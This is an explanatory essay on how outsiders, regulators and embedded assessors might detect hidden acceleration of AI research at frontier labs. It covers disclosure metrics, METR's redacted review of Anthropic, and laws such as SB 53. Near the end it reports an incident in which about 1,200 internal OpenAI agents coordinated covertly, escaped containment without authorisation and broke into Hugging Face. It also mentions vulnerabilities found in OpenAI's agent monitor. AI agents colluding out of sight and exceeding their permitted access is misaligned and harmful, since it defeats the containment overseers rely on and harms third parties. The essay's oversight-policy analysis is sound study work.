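| Revenue and total computing costs | Investors, and everyone once the company publishes accounts | About a quarter | Hard, if auditors check them | Poorly |
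| Risk assessments of internal use | Governments, where the law requires them | Up to three months | Easily, since the company writes them | Poorly, without set indicators |
| Release lag | The company and its evaluators | Months | Easily | Moderately, if other causes of delay are ruled out |
| AI's share of research | The company, which may publish it | About a month at best | Easily, through definitions and grading | Poorly, until people have little left to do |
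| Pace of unreleased models | The company and its evaluators | Weeks to months | Fairly easily | Moderately |
| Split of computing between research and customers | The company | Usually unpublished | Easily, through definitions | Moderately to well |
| Software progress after allowing for staff and chips | The company | Usually unpublished | Fairly easily | Well |

Power use and audited revenue are hard to fake, but we would expect both to rise in either an intelligence explosion or gradual diffusion. Software progress on fixed resources would best reveal a self-sustaining acceleration, but outsiders can't calculate it without the company's records.

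### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish figures on research automation, but they chose their own definitions, so nobody can compare the companies directly. Google has said less. It reported using AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", in a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues. No observation could disprove this statement, and it would have been about as true a year earlier or later.

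A published report can also leave out evidence it relies on without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

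The wording of a disclosure also affects what outsiders can infer from it. In August, Anthropic publicly put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two, though its private report was less certain. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz reports, and in November it said in the filing for its share offering that it might soon meet its threshold of 2. All three statements would be true if the figure had stayed at 1.9 throughout, though someone reading them in order could easily think it was climbing.

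AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their progress. A lab that seems close to automating its own research looks more valuable to investors and more attractive to potential employees. But saying it is close can also bring regulation, alert rivals, or oblige the lab to adopt safeguards that its own policy requires at a certain threshold. A lab that opposes an industry slowdown has a reason to play down how fast AI is advancing, while one that supports a slowdown has a reason to stress it. Anthropic is in the second position, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September.

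Outsiders can't correct for these biases, because they don't know which one was stronger at a given time, but they can give more weight to statements that hurt the company's business. A claim that staff are four times as productive is useful publicity whether there is an intelligence explosion or gradual diffusion. It is expensive for a company to announce that it has crossed a threshold and will delay a model while it adds safeguards, so it is less likely to do this unless it has really crossed the threshold.

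### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as before, is the best test so far of how much an invited outsider can learn. The team saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. One of the most useful records, according to Brinsa, was the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, outsiders can place models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as those that were.

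Interviews provided information that the metrics couldn't. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so even full access to the company's data and people doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

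METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, so it worked from scores it couldn't reproduce. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

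METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's published table describes the redacted material in general terms: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

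The withheld categories correspond closely to the terms of the growth model. Readers learned roughly how fast capabilities were rising, but they did not get the measurements that would help distinguish a one-time speed-up from an explosion.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That argument is strong for anything that describes a training method, but weaker for totals. A rival who read "Our software efficiency now doubles every four months instead of six" (an invented example) would learn that large gains exist, but not how to get them.

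Without the evidence, the public has to treat METR's conclusion as testimony. Suppose someone thinks METR would attribute most of the acceleration to AI 80% of the time if that were true, and 30% of the time if it weren't. For that person, the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, however strong the hidden evidence is. A second team that read the same files and independently reached the same conclusion could raise that ratio, provided it didn't share METR's blind spots.

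METR's independence also matters more when nobody can check its reasoning. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this itself, which is reassuring, but frontier labs want to hire the people who have the skills to assess them.

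Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every hard question correctly. Publication would also make it easier to spot evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so investigators should focus on producing new evidence.

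Cotra's essay is about the risk of losing control, and one benefit she lists is that companies would learn from each other's work. That is a good reason to publish a method for monitoring agents, but it is also the main objection to publishing evidence on research acceleration, because competitors could learn how to accelerate. A fair compromise might be for companies to publish detailed evidence on safety but only a few standard totals on research speed, and to let several independent teams inspect the records behind those totals.

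### Assessors inside the companies

The assessment took eleven weeks, and METR published it a week after finishing. That is quick for an outside review but could be slow in an explosion. On the r = 1.5 path, software improves about fourfold in the three months between the twelfth and fifteenth months after full automation. Embedded assessors, who stay inside a company with access comparable to an employee's, could notice a change while it was happening.

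Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Employee-like access for METR | A scope agreed with each assessor |
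| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them; the others have more limited rights | Each assessor publishes independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison only partly fits, because a bank can't choose its examiner or decline a request for records, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change.

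A right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the reasons for a conclusion, so it matters how narrow Anthropic's redactions are. In the November assessment, most of which took place before the new arrangement was announced, the company could remove anything non-public. If the next one contains estimates of algorithmic progress or an account of the bottlenecks, outsiders will have gained a lot. With OpenAI's arrangement, timing is also a problem. A request to wait three months might be harmless while progress is steady, but on the r = 1.5 path that fourfold improvement would happen during the delay.

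Having METR inside both companies could solve an old problem by letting one team apply the same definitions to both sets of records, so that an agent-hour or a "research task" meant the same thing at each. It would also concentrate a great deal of trust in one small nonprofit. OpenAI's four assessors spread that trust more widely, but if each sees only its own part of the company, none may be able to judge the overall pace.

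Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. That would rule out the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company could still offer evaluators jobs.

Outside evaluators with access to a company can find problems that its own reports miss. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of their report. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Evaluators need continuing access so that they can check fixes as well as find faults.

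### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, comes closest to covering hidden research automation. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks. These summaries aren't public. The act doesn't require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving.

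SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. The law counts fine-tuning and other later training, so a model's total under the law could be higher than Kaplan's. But if training keeps getting more efficient, a growing number of capable models will fall below a threshold based on computation, and that number will grow fastest during a software explosion.

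New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles the Californian law and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Steady acceleration doesn't count as an incident, so this rule wouldn't require a company to report that it had doubled its pace of AI development.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But most of the AI Act's duties for such models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and the act's recitals exclude some purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service. Lawyers could argue either way about whether those duties cover a model that a company uses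 only internally, to do the research behind its next product.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper (January 2026), identified this kind of ambiguity about scope as one of three gaps in American and European rules. Another is that companies assess compliance at particular moments, while internal systems keep changing. In Anthropic's index, for example, the share of research that Claude led rose so quickly that an assessment from March would have been badly out of date by August. The third is that regulators depend on the companies for nearly everything they know about internal use. Chan and colleagues, who cite Kwon and Casper, similarly argue that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a lab's own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

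Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might be expected to apply, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Auditors who check a company's safety controls wouldn't necessarily measure how fast its research is going, so the accord may not help to detect an intelligence explosion unless someone adds that to their job.

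### Reporting to governments

Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Some figures, including the breakdown of research spending, would help to estimate whether an explosion is likely. Others, including AI's share of research contributions and gains in algorithmic efficiency, would help to detect its onset. The reports would also cover oversight: how a company decides to use a model more widely internally, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

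Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and their co-authors also want governments to consider going further, by having independent bodies test models before companies use them internally, or by placing auditors inside some companies. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already do something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies that publish the most, so at least some senior people at both think voluntary publication is not enough.

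Confidential reports to government would avoid the main objection to publishing, which is that rivals would learn too much. But everyone outside government would have to rely on officials' judgement, much as they now rely on METR's. Publishing industry-wide totals, as GovAI suggests, would help a little, but there are so few leading labs that each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others.

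Deciding which companies must report is also difficult. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or passes some threshold for it. But a regulator would need measurements of unreleased models to identify those companies. The regulator could instead start with every company whose released models rank near the top of public indexes. This would be cruder and would miss a company that released nothing, but it wouldn't depend on data that the rule was supposed to produce.

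Toner and colleagues, who reported on the CSET workshop, worried that disclosure mandates could discourage informal sharing. The risk is real because so much of the current evidence is informal. Researchers describe their work at workshops and on social media, and Anthropic's staff gave METR their uplift estimates by clicking emoji in a Slack poll. If such remarks might contradict an official filing, company lawyers would tell people to stop making them. A short list of required numbers, with protection for honest estimates that turn out wrong, would do less damage than a broad duty to disclose anything relevant. Even without a mandate, a company could end informal sharing at any time if it came to see its pace as a decisive advantage.

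Mowshowitz supports a more forceful suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted report. This would need no new law, but it would give legislators only one company's records for one period, and tracking an acceleration requires records from several periods.

### Evidence without the company's help

If a company stopped cooperating, outsiders would have to infer how fast it was progressing from things it couldn't easily hide. The largest are its data centres. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and planning documents often give the power supply, which analysts can use to estimate the number of chips.

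From such estimates, outsiders can work out the most computing a company could be using, but not what the company is using it for. A chip running an automated researcher draws about as much power as one answering customers. Even a major training run could go unnoticed within the normal load. A one-gigawatt site can power roughly 700,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of their top speed would perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Outsiders' estimates for Claude models have also typically been too high, according to Kaplan.

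Power estimates are more useful when combined with prices and revenue. If a company's chip count tripled in a year while customers faced tighter usage limits and sales stayed flat, most of the new computing probably went to research. A costly contract, idle chips or a failed product could produce the same pattern for a quarter or two, but are unlikely to do so for a full year.

Hiring is a weaker clue. A lab that keeps buying chips but stops recruiting researchers may no longer need them, or it may have run short of money or good candidates. Continued hiring is even less informative, because a lab can add people and accelerate at the same time. Anthropic was doing both when one of its researchers named hiring as the main cause of the speed-up.

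Tests of released models give a lower bound on what a lab can do, and its actual capabilities could be far higher. If a public model suddenly made rapid progress on the nanoGPT speedrun, the company's own staff would probably have had access to that ability for weeks or months. Benchmark scores can also overstate ability. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks.

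Customers could collect better evidence from their own work. Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of her colleagues' sessions with Claude Code to see whether such records could put an upper limit on productivity gains. If many organisations did this with each new model, outsiders could detect a jump in those gains without anyone's permission. This evidence would arrive late, and it would not cover the models and enormous computing budgets that only lab staff have.

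Outsiders sometimes learn from accidents what companies don't announce. In 2026, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident showed a lot about how OpenAI was running agents and how well it contained them, but little about how fast its research was moving. Outsiders would have learned nothing this way from a lab with better containment.

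A whistleblower inside a lab could disclose what the other methods miss, such as an unreleased model that had taken over the lab's research. SB 53 protects certain employees who work on safety when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Doubling the pace of research is not clearly either of these, so an employee who revealed only that might have no protection. A whistleblower's impression would also be weak evidence, given how much Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the effect of AI on their own work. Internal records of how long each doubling of software efficiency had taken would be far more convincing, but few employees would have access to them in a company that was trying to hide an acceleration.
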